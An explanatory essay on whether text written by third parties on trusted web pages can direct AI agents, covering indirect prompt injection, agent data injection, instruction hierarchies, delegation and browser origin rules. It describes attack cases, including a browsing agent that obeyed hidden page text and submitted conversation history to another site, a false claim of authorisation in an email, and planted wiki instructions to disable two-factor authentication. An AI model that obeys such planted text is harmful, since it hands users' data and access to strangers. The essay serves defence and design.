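# Third-party text inside trusted web pages: can it gain authority over an AI agent, and how should its origin be tracked?

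## What a mixed page is, and what it means for text to have authority

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model reads outside content and acts through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. People use agents to shop, plan trips, answer email and fix software. Much of this work happens on web pages, and many web pages have more than one author. An online shop shows customers' reviews beside its own prices, a code-hosting service shows bug reports from anyone with an account, and a newspaper sells space on its pages to advertisers.

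Third-party text is text on a page written by anyone other than the site's operator. A mixed page contains both third-party text and the operator's own text, and the host site is the site that serves the page and that the user has chosen to trust. Most people easily tell the two kinds of text apart. When they see a box headed "Reviews" on a shop's page, they know that the shop did not write what is in it. An AI agent may fail to do this, and can then give a stranger's words authority that the stranger never had.

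### A bow tie from a trusted shop

Suppose Alice asks her agent to "order the best-reviewed bow tie" from a shop she trusts. The product page holds the shop's own buttons and prices, a description by the marketplace seller who stocks the tie, customer reviews, and an advertisement. The example follows *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026), which proposes a defence for web agents and divides page content by owner.

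| Owner | What it owns on the bow-tie page | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|
| Site developer | Menus, prices, the "Add to cart" button, account settings | The shop's own staff |
| User | Reviews and comments | Anyone with a customer account |
| Hosted party | The seller's listing | Any merchant whom the shop admits to its marketplace |
| External party | The advertisement, an embedded social media post | Advertisers and other companies whose content the shop embeds |

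"User" in this table means a user of the shop, not the person who gave the agent its task. Alice is both, so under Villa and Tan's scheme even her own display name counts as user content.

Content on a real page is harder to divide by owner than a table suggests. The shop's software calculates the average star rating from scores that strangers gave. A seller may choose the product's title, which the shop then prints in its own heading. The agent could ignore the advertisement, but it can't skip everything outsiders wrote, because finding the best-reviewed tie requires reading reviews.

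### How the page reaches the model

A language model acts on the text in its context window, which is the text it can take in at one time. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent fills this window. The agent starts with the developer's system prompt, which describes the available tools and sets rules of behaviour, and then adds the user's request. The model returns an action, such as opening a page, and the agent runs the tool and adds the result to the context. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete. By the time Alice's agent is ready to buy, the developer's rules, her one-line request and the whole product page, including the reviews, are in the same sequence of text.

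Choi and colleagues sort this material into instructions, which are meant to guide the model, and agent data, which the agent retrieves or produces as it works. The division resembles the one between code and data in ordinary software, except that nothing enforces it. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. He writes that a model only ever predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and that at this level it has no separate categories for data and instructions. Developers can train a model to favour instructions from the right place, or mark the data sections for it, but in his view these measures try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

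Prompt injection exploits this gap. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) uses the common division into two forms, which it takes from Greshake and colleagues (2023). In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes into the model's instruction channel, for example by typing into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes into data that the model will later take in. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve it. Attacks through Alice's shop are all indirect, since a reviewer doesn't have or need access to her conversation with the agent.

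*Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, from the browser company Brave, describes a test of Tabstack, a Mozilla service that lets agents browse the web. Researchers asked Tabstack to summarise a page in which they had hidden some text. Instead of producing a summary, the agent went to another site, filled in a form with the conversation history and submitted it. Mozilla confirmed the flaw in May 2026 and a fix on 1 June. The researchers controlled the whole page, so the test shows that an agent can obey text it reads, but not that it is more likely to do so on a trusted site.

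### Why trust in a site does not reach every sentence on it

Alice trusts the shop to charge the price shown, send the goods and protect her card number. That doesn't give her a reason to trust a remark by a customer the shop has never met. The domain name in the address bar identifies who served the page, but not who wrote each paragraph.

A security system for browsing agents has little to rely on besides the page's domain. When an agent calls a tool for sending email, software can check the recipient, subject and body in the call. A browsing agent's action is more like "click element 101". Villa and Tan point out that the same click might complete Alice's purchase, answer a review or open an advertisement, and that the domain is the only dependable description that comes with it. They judge the domain too coarse. A rule that confined the agent to the shop's domain would still let the agent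 leak Alice's card number to an attacker in a public reply to a review or in a direct message to another customer.

Browser makers treat content on reputable sites as a possible source of attack. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) writes that indirect prompt injection can appear in user reviews and third-party content in iframes (frames that display material from elsewhere within a page), as well as on malicious sites. Chrome's automated attack tests prioritize social media posts and advertisements because they reach many people.

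It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the operator's own text is safe and only strangers' text needs watching. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems and confirmed 12,075 of them by manual review. They then classified each by who had put it there:

| Who introduced the instruction | Instructions | Share | Pages | Sites |
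|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| Hosted contributors, such as people who post job advertisements | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and posts | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

These shares are a poor measure of how dangerous each group is. One decision by an operator can place the same line on thousands of pages, which inflates the top row. Many of the instructions in the researchers' wider collection are meant to protect content from AI systems or to expose bots. The search also began from a list of 3,963 known phrases, so it would miss an attack that used none of them. The count does show that who wrote a text and whether they wrote it in good faith are separate questions. If we know that the shop wrote a sentence, we know who is answerable for it, but not whether Alice's agent should act on it.

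### Obeyed, mistaken for the site's data, or believed

A stranger's text can gain standing with an agent in three ways, and the bow-tie page has room for all of them.

The agent may obey the third-party text. For example, a reviewer writes directions for shopping agents, and Alice's agent carries them out as though she had given them, perhaps by posting her card details in a reply. This is usually called instruction injection. The review has gained authority to instruct, meaning that the agent treats its directions as ones it should carry out.

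The agent may instead mistake the text for the site's own data. The reviewer gives no orders, but writes part of his review so that the model takes it for something the shop's software produced, such as a separate review by another customer or the identifier of a button. The agent still tries to do what Alice asked, but it misreads the page and orders the wrong tie or presses the wrong button. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection.

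Their notation makes the difference exact. Let *I* stand for the instructions, *T* for trusted data (what the tool or site software generates, such as a sender's address), *U* for untrusted data (what outsiders can write, such as the body of an email), and *A* for the attacker's text. In both attacks *A* really sits inside *U*. Instruction injection succeeds when the model responds almost as if *A* had been among the instructions:

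LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, (*T*, *U*))

Agent data injection succeeds when the model responds almost as if *A* had been among the trusted data:

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* + *A*, *U*))

A defence that keeps *A* out of *I* therefore does nothing, by itself, to keep it out of *T*.

Finally, the agent may believe the text because of where it appears. The seller's description calls the tie hand-sewn silk, and the agent tells Alice that "according to the shop" it is hand-sewn silk. The model has correctly read the description as a description, but it has given the claim the credibility (the weight that a factual statement receives) of a company that never made it. Fake reviews work in the same way. Villa and Tan exclude them from their defence as a platform moderation problem that is older than web agents. This is a sensible limit for a tool that restricts which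 buttons an agent may press, but if Alice ends up with a polyester tie, the errand has failed whatever the cause.

In practice, believing a text and obeying it are hard to separate. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) counts as prompt injection an apartment listing written to trick an AI into recommending it regardless of the user's preferences. The listing could do that with a command or a well-chosen lie. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible pretexts. It describes an email that outside researchers had reported in 2025, which said the assistant already had authorisation to look up employee records and submit them. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request. The false claim of permission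 had most of the effect that a direct command would have had. To catch such a claim, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context it would need.

### What agents do and what they ought to do

Asking whether text has authority can mean asking whether agents in fact follow directions they find in reviews and listings. Researchers usually measure this with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal as the study defines it. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injected instructions of the sort they had found on the web. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% where the format preserved the page's structure. Most of the injections were crude and the models only had to summarise, so these figures do not apply to a determined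 attacker targeting an agent that can spend money.

Whether text has authority over an agent can also mean whether the agent should act on its directions. Success rates don't measure this. Hidden text influenced the Tabstack agent when it filled in the form, even though the agent had no obligation to follow that text. The current version of OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* says that the company trains models to distinguish trusted from untrusted instructions. Such training presupposes a standard, set in advance, for which instructions deserve trust.

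Third-party text should sometimes affect what an agent does. When Alice asked for the *best-reviewed* tie, she gave the reviewers a say in which tie she gets, but not in where her card number goes. An agent that changes its choice after reading a bad review is working properly, so a change in behaviour is not by itself a sign that the agent has given the text authority to instruct it.

Computer security calls an agent that confuses whose authority it is using a "confused deputy". The term comes from Hardy (1988), *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing information.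 Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permissions and the user's request, but no way to specify which it was using for each file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. With capabilities, the compiler would not use its own permissions to write to a file named by a user.

Alice's agent is a deputy in this sense. It holds her login, address and saved card, which a reviewer does not have. If it posts the card number because of something in a review, it has used her access for the reviewer's purposes. David C thinks the comparison is apt, except that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage. He also cites a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista,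 that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's information it is processing. Applied literally to the bow tie, the rule would protect the card but also stop the agent from buying the tie, because a reviewer has no right to spend Alice's money and the agent would lose that right as soon as it read a review. To finish the job safely, the agent has to let the reviews influence only which tie it chooses.

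## When text found on a page may rightly direct an agent

Alice's request for the best-reviewed tie let strangers' reviews influence which tie the agent chose. She didn't specify how much influence they should have, and few users do. When a page contains directions the user hasn't mentioned, the agent needs a rule for deciding whether to follow them.

There are three main proposals. On the information-only view, the agent may learn from retrieved text but takes instructions only from the people it works for. On the delegation view, retrieved text can instruct the agent, but only if someone with that authority has delegated some of it for a limited purpose. On the judgement view, the agent should decide in each case how far it should rely on a source. Model developers have published rules that draw on all three.

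### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. Root rules, which only OpenAI can write and nobody can override, come first. OpenAI's system messages come next, followed by the developer of the application, the user, and then guidelines that context alone is enough to override. The last level is "No Authority", which holds tool outputs, quoted text and images. Models must treat any instructions in this material as information.

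A web page reaches an agent as the output of a tool, so all of its text starts with no authority, whether the shop or a reviewer wrote it. A reviewer therefore can't gain authority over Alice's agent through the shop, because the shop's text has no authority over the agent either. The shop does set the price and the terms of sale, which the agent must accept to buy the tie, but these are facts about an offer, not orders to the agent.

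If the shop builds its own shopping assistant, however, it becomes the developer, and its instructions outrank the customer's. The comments on its site still have no authority. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer asks the model whether a comment on a post is spam, and the comment includes a note telling language models that it isn't. The correct answer is that it is spam, even though the developer gave the model the comment.

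OpenAI has tightened this ranking over time. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, records that the first Model Spec, published in 2024, ranked platform highest, followed by developer, user and tool. The 2024 text already told models to treat instructions in tool outputs and quoted text as information, and by October 2025 OpenAI had explicitly given tool outputs no authority. Researchers call this kind of ranking an instruction hierarchy, and training a model to respect one is a separate problem from writing it.

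OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a move towards models that understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists an update to the chain of command among the changes, but thezvi compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". That judgement covers the hierarchy as a whole, not the wording of each rule under it. Manipulation by third parties is now a separate risk category, whereas in 2025 OpenAI mentioned malicious instructions on websites as one cause of "misaligned goals".

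These rules describe a target for model behavior. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Model Spec is not a claim about how models already behave, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports the same caveat for the October 2026 version.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and act, the hope is that Claude will understand its situation well enough to construct any rule the company might have written. The constitution also names Claude's "principals", which the news site The Decoder explains as the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. They are Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. (An operator in this sense runs the product that contains Claude, not the website that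 Claude visits.)

Neither a reviewer nor the shop whose page Claude is reading is on this list, so neither can give Claude orders merely by writing on the page. The list doesn't cover what happens when a principal asks Claude to follow a page that several people wrote. Anthropic says it might give Claude supplementary guidelines on matters such as tool integrations, and these may contain some of the detail. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi lists claims of authority and prompt injections among the specific questions the document raises.

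### Exceptions to the default

OpenAI lets developers and users delegate some of their authority to text that would otherwise have none. In an example from the October 2025 Spec, a customer service assistant for a company called Acme is not allowed to offer free shipping. The developer passes on a customer's saved preferences and tells the model to follow them on style but ignore anything that affects substance. The preferences ask for a thank-you line at the end of each reply and for any shipping discount the customer requests. The correct reply refuses free shipping and ends with the thank-you line. OpenAI marks two other replies as wrong. One gives free shipping, which treats the preferences as having too much authority, and the other leaves out the thank-you line, which treats them as having too little.

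A user may also delegate without saying so. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to respect the project's README, a file that explains how the project works, and its AGENTS file, which contains directions for coding agents. Where the user's wishes are less clear, OpenAI's advice depends on relevance and risk:

| Directions in a tool's output | What the agent should do |
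|---|---|
| Clearly unrelated to the task | Ignore them |
| Clearly intended by the user, and low risk | Follow them |
| Possibly intended, but with serious possible side effects | Ask the user |
| Anything else | Act on a best guess and state the assumption prominently |

The agent should also consider which tool call produced the text, how trustworthy the source is, and how much the user knows about and controls its contents. An AGENTS file in the project's own directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none.

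These criteria work best when a file or page has one author. A page with several authors arrives through one tool call from one address, so the criteria give the agent no direct way to treat its authors differently. In the closest example in the 2025 Spec, an employee asks the agent to carry out the security updates described on a company wiki page, but an attacker has added instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The agent should notice that these instructions contradict normal security practice and ask before changing anything.

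In this example the agent catches the attack because the added instructions look wrong. If the attacker had asked staff to install a particular remote-support program, the request might have looked like ordinary IT work. To catch that, the agent would need to know who wrote each part of the page.

### The case for each view

A stranger who writes on a web page has no duty to Alice and usually doesn't know that she exists, so there seems to be no reason for her agent to give any weight to his order itself. If he writes "run this command", the useful part is the implied claim that the command installs the program. The agent can check this claim against Alice's request and run the command because it serves her purpose, without deciding which strangers are entitled to give it orders. This is the strongest argument for the information-only view, which still allows a page to affect what the agent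 does in many ways.

Text can rightly change what an agent does even if it contains no instruction. In an example from the October 2026 Spec, quoted by thezvi, a user asks for pad thai, and an old order confirmation in her email mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note to the new order, though the email doesn't instruct it to.

The information-only view is harder to apply to directions that people follow because someone is entitled to set them. An employee who asks her agent to follow the IT department's procedure wants that procedure followed, whether or not the agent finds every step sensible. Similarly, if a tax form requires a surname in capitals, the agent should use capitals because the tax office decides how its forms are filled in. There is no claim for the agent to check.

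The delegation view explains these cases. The employee asks the agent to follow the procedure, so the agent follows it on her authority. Every direction it carries out traces back to someone entitled to give it. On this view, nobody can delegate more authority than they have. Acme's customer couldn't authorize free shipping in the chat, so he couldn't authorize it through his saved preferences either.

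Permission for one purpose doesn't extend to others, however broad its wording. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the October 2026 Spec in which a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means. Customer service says only bereaved travellers are exempt. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, and must admit it failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another example, a user lets it pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but this standing permission has an exception concerning the bank details.

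Most users, however, never state what they are delegating, and having to do so would be tedious. A person running an errand who sees a sign reading "please use the other door" uses the other door without checking whether his employer authorised him to follow the sign. Supporters of the judgement view want agents to have the same good sense. No list of rules written in advance could cover every sign, form and help page that an agent will meet.

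An agent that relies on judgement can be misled because an attacker can write much of the evidence it uses, such as a false statement that the user has already approved a transfer. OpenAI addresses this by telling models not to let lower-level content influence how they interpret higher-level instructions, so a comment can't be used as evidence of its own authority. In its March 2026 post, the company says more generally that explicit rules make behaviour more predictable, give the public something to dispute, and make up for what a model can't see of the user's situation. It also accepts that rules won't be enough as agents become more autonomous, and that trust will increasingly depend on dispositions such as respecting the limits of a task.

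The delegation and judgement views disagree most clearly about a reliable source that nobody asked the agent to follow. Suppose Alice wants a summary of an article on a respected security site, and the article urges all readers to change their passwords today. Even if the advice is excellent, her agent would do better to include it in the summary and let her decide. If reliability were enough to confer authority, the agent should start changing her passwords instead. The site's reliability is a reason to believe the advice, but Alice decides what her agent does with her accounts. The agent still needs judgement to work out what she has delegated, because she rarely states it.

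### Intent-to-execution integrity

Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, make delegation part of their definition of security. They compare an agent to a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves as the source code prescribes. An agent translates a request into tool calls, and they consider it secure if its actions faithfully reflect what the user intended. Security in this sense requires four properties to hold at once. The examples in the table apply these properties to Alice's errand.

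| Property | What it requires | How it could fail when Alice buys a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction Integrity | Every action traces back to an authenticated user's instruction | A review tells the agent to post her card number, and it does |
| Data Flow Integrity | Data moves between tools only as its origin permits | Her home address ends up in a public question to the seller |
| Judgment Integrity | Irrelevant manipulation leaves the agent's decisions unchanged | The seller's boasts sway the choice of tie |
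| Tool Integrity | Each tool does only what it declares | A shopping plug-in secretly copies her passwords |

Qu and colleagues cover delegation under Instruction Integrity. When a user explicitly trusts outside content, as in "follow this recipe", the resulting actions count as authorised "within the delegated scope". They don't explain how to determine what that scope includes. The recipe's steps are clearly inside it and a request to subscribe to the cook's newsletter is outside, but a reader's comment recommending half the sugar is harder to place. Their wording also covers only explicit delegation, which leaves out a user who doesn't mention a README but expects the agent to respect it.

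The other three properties limit the damage if a user delegates too much. Qu and colleagues reason that at each step an agent either thinks, constructs an action or carries one out, and that an attacker has to corrupt one of these. Judgment Integrity protects thinking, Instruction and Data Flow Integrity protect construction, and Tool Integrity protects execution. Suppose an installation guide includes a step that sends a file of passwords to the guide's author. The step would violate Data Flow Integrity if the author is not an authorised recipient of the passwords, even though the user's instruction to "follow the guide" might seem to authorise it.

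They define Judgment Integrity with an equation. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the untrusted data the agent must read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) the agent's decision. Let *δ* be an addition to the data that wouldn't change the answer a correct reasoner would give. Then the agent's decision shouldn't change either:

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

For Alice, the result depends on how she words her request. A fake five-star review can change which tie is *best-reviewed*, so the equation doesn't require her agent to resist it. If she had asked for the *best-made* tie, the same review would be irrelevant to the correct answer and should not change the agent's choice. Qu and colleagues describe this property as the least developed of the four. They found no existing defence that fully covers all four, and they present the set as a standard to aim at.

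### Four cases

Suppose Alice asks her agent to install a program from a code-hosting site, and the README lists four commands. She hasn't mentioned the README, but a request to install a program normally includes installing it the way its developers describe, so she has implicitly authorised the agent to follow the README's installation steps. If the README also includes an instruction to post a favourable review of the project, the agent should ignore it, because her request doesn't cover that. If it includes an instruction to provide the password to her cloud storage, the agent should stop and ask her.

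The people who wrote the README may well be strangers to Alice. But she has decided to run their program on her computer, so following their installation commands usually requires little more trust than she has already given them. This reasoning doesn't apply to a README that the agent happens to read while researching something else, because she hasn't chosen to install anything.

Next, the program crashes, and Alice finds a public thread in which several people propose fixes. She tells the agent to apply the fix from the maintainer, the person who runs the project. Because she specified whose fix to apply, her permission covers only the one the maintainer posted, even if another is better and all of them are in the same thread on a site she trusts. The agent needs a reliable record of who wrote each comment, because a stranger may be able to make a post look like the maintainer's.

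The other comments are still worth reading. If two users report that the maintainer's fix deleted their settings, the agent should tell Alice before applying it. Those users have no authority to cancel her instruction, but she would want to know. If the maintainer writes "use Dana's patch above", Dana's patch becomes the maintainer's fix, because Alice left the choice of fix to the maintainer. The maintainer approved the patch as it stood at the time, so if Dana later edits her comment, the agent shouldn't assume that the approval covers the new text.

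"Follow the instructions on this page" is harder to interpret, because Alice hasn't specified whose instructions she means. Suppose the page is a guide to resetting a router, and a reader has commented that after step 3 you should also turn off the firewall. Alice's permission covers only the guide, unless she has shown that she wants readers' suggestions too. Her words literally include the comment, but OpenAI asks models to respect the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and people who point to a guide usually mean the guide. Alice may never have seen the comments. Since turning off a firewall could do serious harm, the agent should leave it on, or ask her if it has reason to think she wants it off.

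Another commenter might write that the button in step 3 has moved to a different menu on newer routers. The agent can reasonably look there, because it is using the comment as information about how to complete a step that Alice has authorised. The firewall comment adds a new action with new consequences, and nobody with authority has asked for it.

In the 2025 Spec, the duty to control side effects was a root rule that no user could waive. In October 2026 it became a user-level principle, as thezvi notes, so users can now explicitly override it. If Alice adds "don't stop to ask me", the agent may have more freedom in carrying out the guide, but she still hasn't told it to follow the comments.

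Finally, suppose the site's owner has copied a comment into the guide, under the words "Great tip from Dana". Alice has delegated nothing to Dana, but she has asked the agent to follow the owner's guide, and anyone who writes a guide may take steps from other people. If the owner presents Dana's tip as something to do, it becomes one of the guide's steps, and Alice's permission covers it. The tip has gained authority because the owner chose to adopt it, not because it appears on his site. Security engineers call a formal version of such a decision an endorsement.

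The owner's approval covers only the sentences he quoted, not the rest of Dana's comment or anything she writes later. Even then, he may have admired her explanation without recommending that anyone act on it. A "top comment" label may only reflect a count of votes, with no decision by the owner. He also can't authorise through Dana what he couldn't authorise himself. The owner of a router guide has no authority to ask for Alice's bank password, so quoting a reader who asks for it gives the request no authority. OpenAI applies a similar limit when an agent hands work to other agents or third parties, who must stay within the scope that the user agreed to.

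### What a total ban would cost

The main objection to the information-only view is that a total ban on following retrieved instructions would prevent ordinary tasks. Alice couldn't have her agent follow a guide or apply a named fix, even if she asked it to. A defender of the ban can reply that Alice makes the guide's steps part of her own request when she points to it, much as a contract can include another document by naming it. The agent would then be obeying Alice, and the guide would only supply the details. This is a fair reply, but it is still a form of delegation, and the agent would still have to work out whether she had included the comments.

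How much a ban restricts an agent also depends on whether it covers only the text's authority or any influence the text might have. An agent can deny a README any authority and still read it, work out which commands Alice needs and run them. Some stricter security designs fix which tools the agent will call before it sees any untrusted text. Qu and colleagues regard this separation as a strong way to enforce Instruction Integrity, because a stranger's words then can't change the choice of tools. They also warn that it severely restricts agents in tasks where the next step depends on what they find. Installing a program from its README is such a task, since the agent can't plan the commands before reading them. Relaxing the separation makes the agent more useful but brings back the risk that the agent will mistake a stranger's instruction for the user's. Qu and colleagues argue this from the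 design of such systems and don't measure how much usefulness agents lose.

An attack success rate can't measure it either, because an agent that ignored every instruction on every page would score perfectly against injection but be useless for following a guide. A fair test would include both pages whose directions the user wants followed and pages with injected ones. It would count wanted directions ignored as well as injected ones followed, as OpenAI does in the Acme example. Alongside its March 2026 post, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as much of the Spec as possible with few examples. A few examples can show that a model has misunderstood a rule, but they can't give a reliable error rate for something as varied as mixed pages.

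The agent could instead ask Alice before every retrieved step. OpenAI warns that people who must confirm trivial actions may get used to confirming everything, and Alice might then approve the firewall step without reading it. The company prefers that the user and agent agree in advance on the limits of a task, including which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop and ask. It compares this to capability-based security, which Hardy proposed for confused deputies. Alice might say, "Follow the guide, but ask me before you change any security settings." The agent could then reset the router without interrupting her at each step, but it would have to ask before changing the firewall, whoever had suggested the change.

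## How browsers keep owners apart, and how that separation is lost when an agent reads the page

An agent that has to apply the maintainer's fix, or follow a guide but not the comments under it, needs to know where each part of a page came from. Web browsers already keep some of this information. For decades they have displayed pages that combine material from several companies, with rules that stop one company's programs from interfering with another's. But those rules apply to programs, and most of the information behind them is lost when software turns a page into input for a language model.

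### What a site hands over when it embeds something

Browsers separate owners by origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines an origin as the combination of an address's scheme (such as https), host (such as www.example.com) and port (a number that identifies a service on the host). Under the same-origin policy, content can interact freely with other content from the same origin, but the browser restricts what it can do with content from elsewhere. *Same Origin Policy & iframe* (Kosaka) demonstrates this with a page that can read a secret message in an embedded frame from its own origin, but loses access when the frame's address changes to another site.

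The restriction mostly concerns reading. W3C's *Same Origin Policy*, a wiki page from the web's main standards body, explains that a page can generally send information to another origin but not receive it from there. A ban on sending would also ban links between sites.

The way a site embeds an outside company's material determines what that company can do on the page. The shop could add the advertisement to the bow-tie page in several ways, and Alice might see the same picture with any of them.

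| How the shop embeds the advertisement | Origin it runs under | What its code can do |
|---|---|---|
| As a script included directly in the page | The shop's | Read and change anything on the page, including the card field |
| In a frame from the advertiser's address | The advertiser's | Run inside the frame, but not read the shop's page |
| In a sandboxed frame with default settings | A new origin that matches no other | Nothing, because the browser turns off scripts and forms |
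| As an image | None that matters | Nothing, because an image is passive content |

A directly included script gets the shop's powers even though it comes from the advertiser's server. Barth explains that including a script by its address amounts to trusting whatever that address returns. A frame gives the advertiser only part of the screen. Embedding can therefore give an outsider the site's authority, but only through some mechanisms, and the site's developers choose which one to use.

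The policy makes no distinctions within an origin. Barth gives the example of a university whose students publish their pages under one host name, so their sites all share an origin, which the university may not want. He advises browser developers against granting a privilege to only part of an origin, because the rest can usually obtain it anyway. On the bow-tie page, the prices, the seller's listing and the reviews arrive in one document from the shop's server, so the browser assigns them all to the shop's origin.

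### When a review turns into a program

A review that shares the shop's origin is harmless to a browser if it is only text, but HTML can also contain code. If a reviewer submits a script and the shop copies it into the page unchanged, every customer who opens the page has a browser running that script with the shop's powers. Security engineers call this stored cross-site scripting, because the site stores the attacker's script and delivers it to the victims. Barth describes it as a site leaking its origin's authority to untrusted content. The web security company Invicti calls the Samy worm of 2005 the most famous case. It began as a MySpace user's prank and reached more than a million people within 20 hours.

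OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers, recommends two main defences. The first, output encoding, replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as angle brackets, with codes that the browser displays as ordinary characters. Customers then see the reviewer's script as text. Encoding would also disable bold type and links, so a site that lets users format their reviews needs the second defence, a sanitiser, which removes dangerous markup and keeps the rest.

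A site can add a content security policy, which lists what the page may load. OWASP treats the policy as an extra layer of defence because developers easily make mistakes when setting it up. The site can also put strangers' content in sandboxed frames. WHATWG's *The iframe element*, part of the HTML standard, gives the example of a blog that puts each reader's comment in its own sandboxed frame. A script that got past the blog's other defences would not run there. But if a site re-enables scripts in a frame and also lets the frame's content keep the site's own origin, that content can remove the sandbox and reload itself without it.

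All these defences work because HTML and JavaScript have exact rules. Given a piece of text and its position in the page, a developer can tell whether a browser will run it.

### From the shop's HTML to the model's tokens

An agent has to convert the page into a form that a model can process. Some agents use the accessibility tree, a structured outline that browsers produce for screen readers and other aids, with entries such as *button, "Add to cart"*. Others take a screenshot or use an extractor, a program that keeps the text of a page and discards the markup. Many combine these methods. The table shows how the bow-tie page changes in the process.

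| Stage | What the software has | What it no longer has |
|---|---|---|
| HTML from the shop | Prices, listing and reviews in one document, with the advertisement in a frame | The shop's database record of which account wrote each review |
| Page on the screen | Boxes, headings, colours and a "Sponsored" label | Metadata and hidden text, which remain in the document |
| Accessibility tree | The type and name of each element | Developers' names for containers, such as "review-card" |
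| Extracted text | The words, in order | Boxes and styling, including whether a person could see the words |
| Screenshot | The page's appearance | The document's structure and the frames' addresses |
| Tool result | One block of content from one address | Any separate label for each owner's part |
| Tokens | One sequence with the system prompt and Alice's request | Any enforced division between the page and the request |

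Some of the separation is lost before the agent reads the page. The shop's server records which account submitted each review, but the page may show only a display name, which is also text the reviewer chose. The HTML still contains clues, such as a "Reviews" heading or a container that the shop's developers named "review-card". Villa and Tan give their agent an accessibility tree because it is shorter than the full document, but their defence uses the full document for the finer detail it needs to label each part.

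Text extraction turns these clues into ordinary words. The heading "Reviews" becomes a line of text, and nothing marks where the reviews end. A reviewer can write a line that looks like the next heading, and in the extracted text it will look the same as one of the shop's headings. A screenshot keeps the boxes, so a model can use the layout much as Alice does. But it combines the advertisement and the shop's page into one image, which doesn't record their different origins.

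Products differ greatly in how much of a page they give the model. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in agents for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They built test pages with frames and hidden elements and asked each agent about the contents. They tested OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, with and without its Agent Mode.

| Browser agent | Used content in frames from other origins | Used hidden elements |
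|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas without Agent Mode | No | Yes |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No |
| Edge with CoPilot | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No |

A "no" means that the agent did not use the content in these tests. Sometimes the browser never supplies the content, and sometimes the model may receive it but not use it. The second case is weaker protection because a cleverer prompt might change the model's response. The researchers could not always tell which had happened, but they could with Firefox because it displayed the exact prompt it sent to the model. That prompt contained the outer page's text and gave no sign that the page had a frame.

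### Text that a person never sees

Alice could check a page for suspicious text, but only the text she can see. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, tested how much more than that reaches a model. He published a fake council page about bin collections and planted six instructions in it for AI systems. Four of them reached the model as ordinary page text:

- text in a block that the page's styling told browsers not to display
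- white text on a white background
- text in an element one pixel in size
- a visible note addressed to AI assistants

The other two were in an HTML comment (a note for developers that browsers don't display) and in an image's alt text, the description that screen readers read aloud. According to Saxton, extractors collect a page's text without applying its styling, so they collect hidden text along with visible text. They skipped the comment and the alt text because neither is part of the page's text proper.

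He asked about bin collections in three ways, including through an agent that could run commands and send email. Each time the system answered correctly, reported the four instructions as untrusted text and did not carry them out. This was one page on one person's home system, so it is weak evidence of how often agents obey hidden text. The extraction result will probably generalise better, since any extractor that ignores styling will pass on text that the styling hides.

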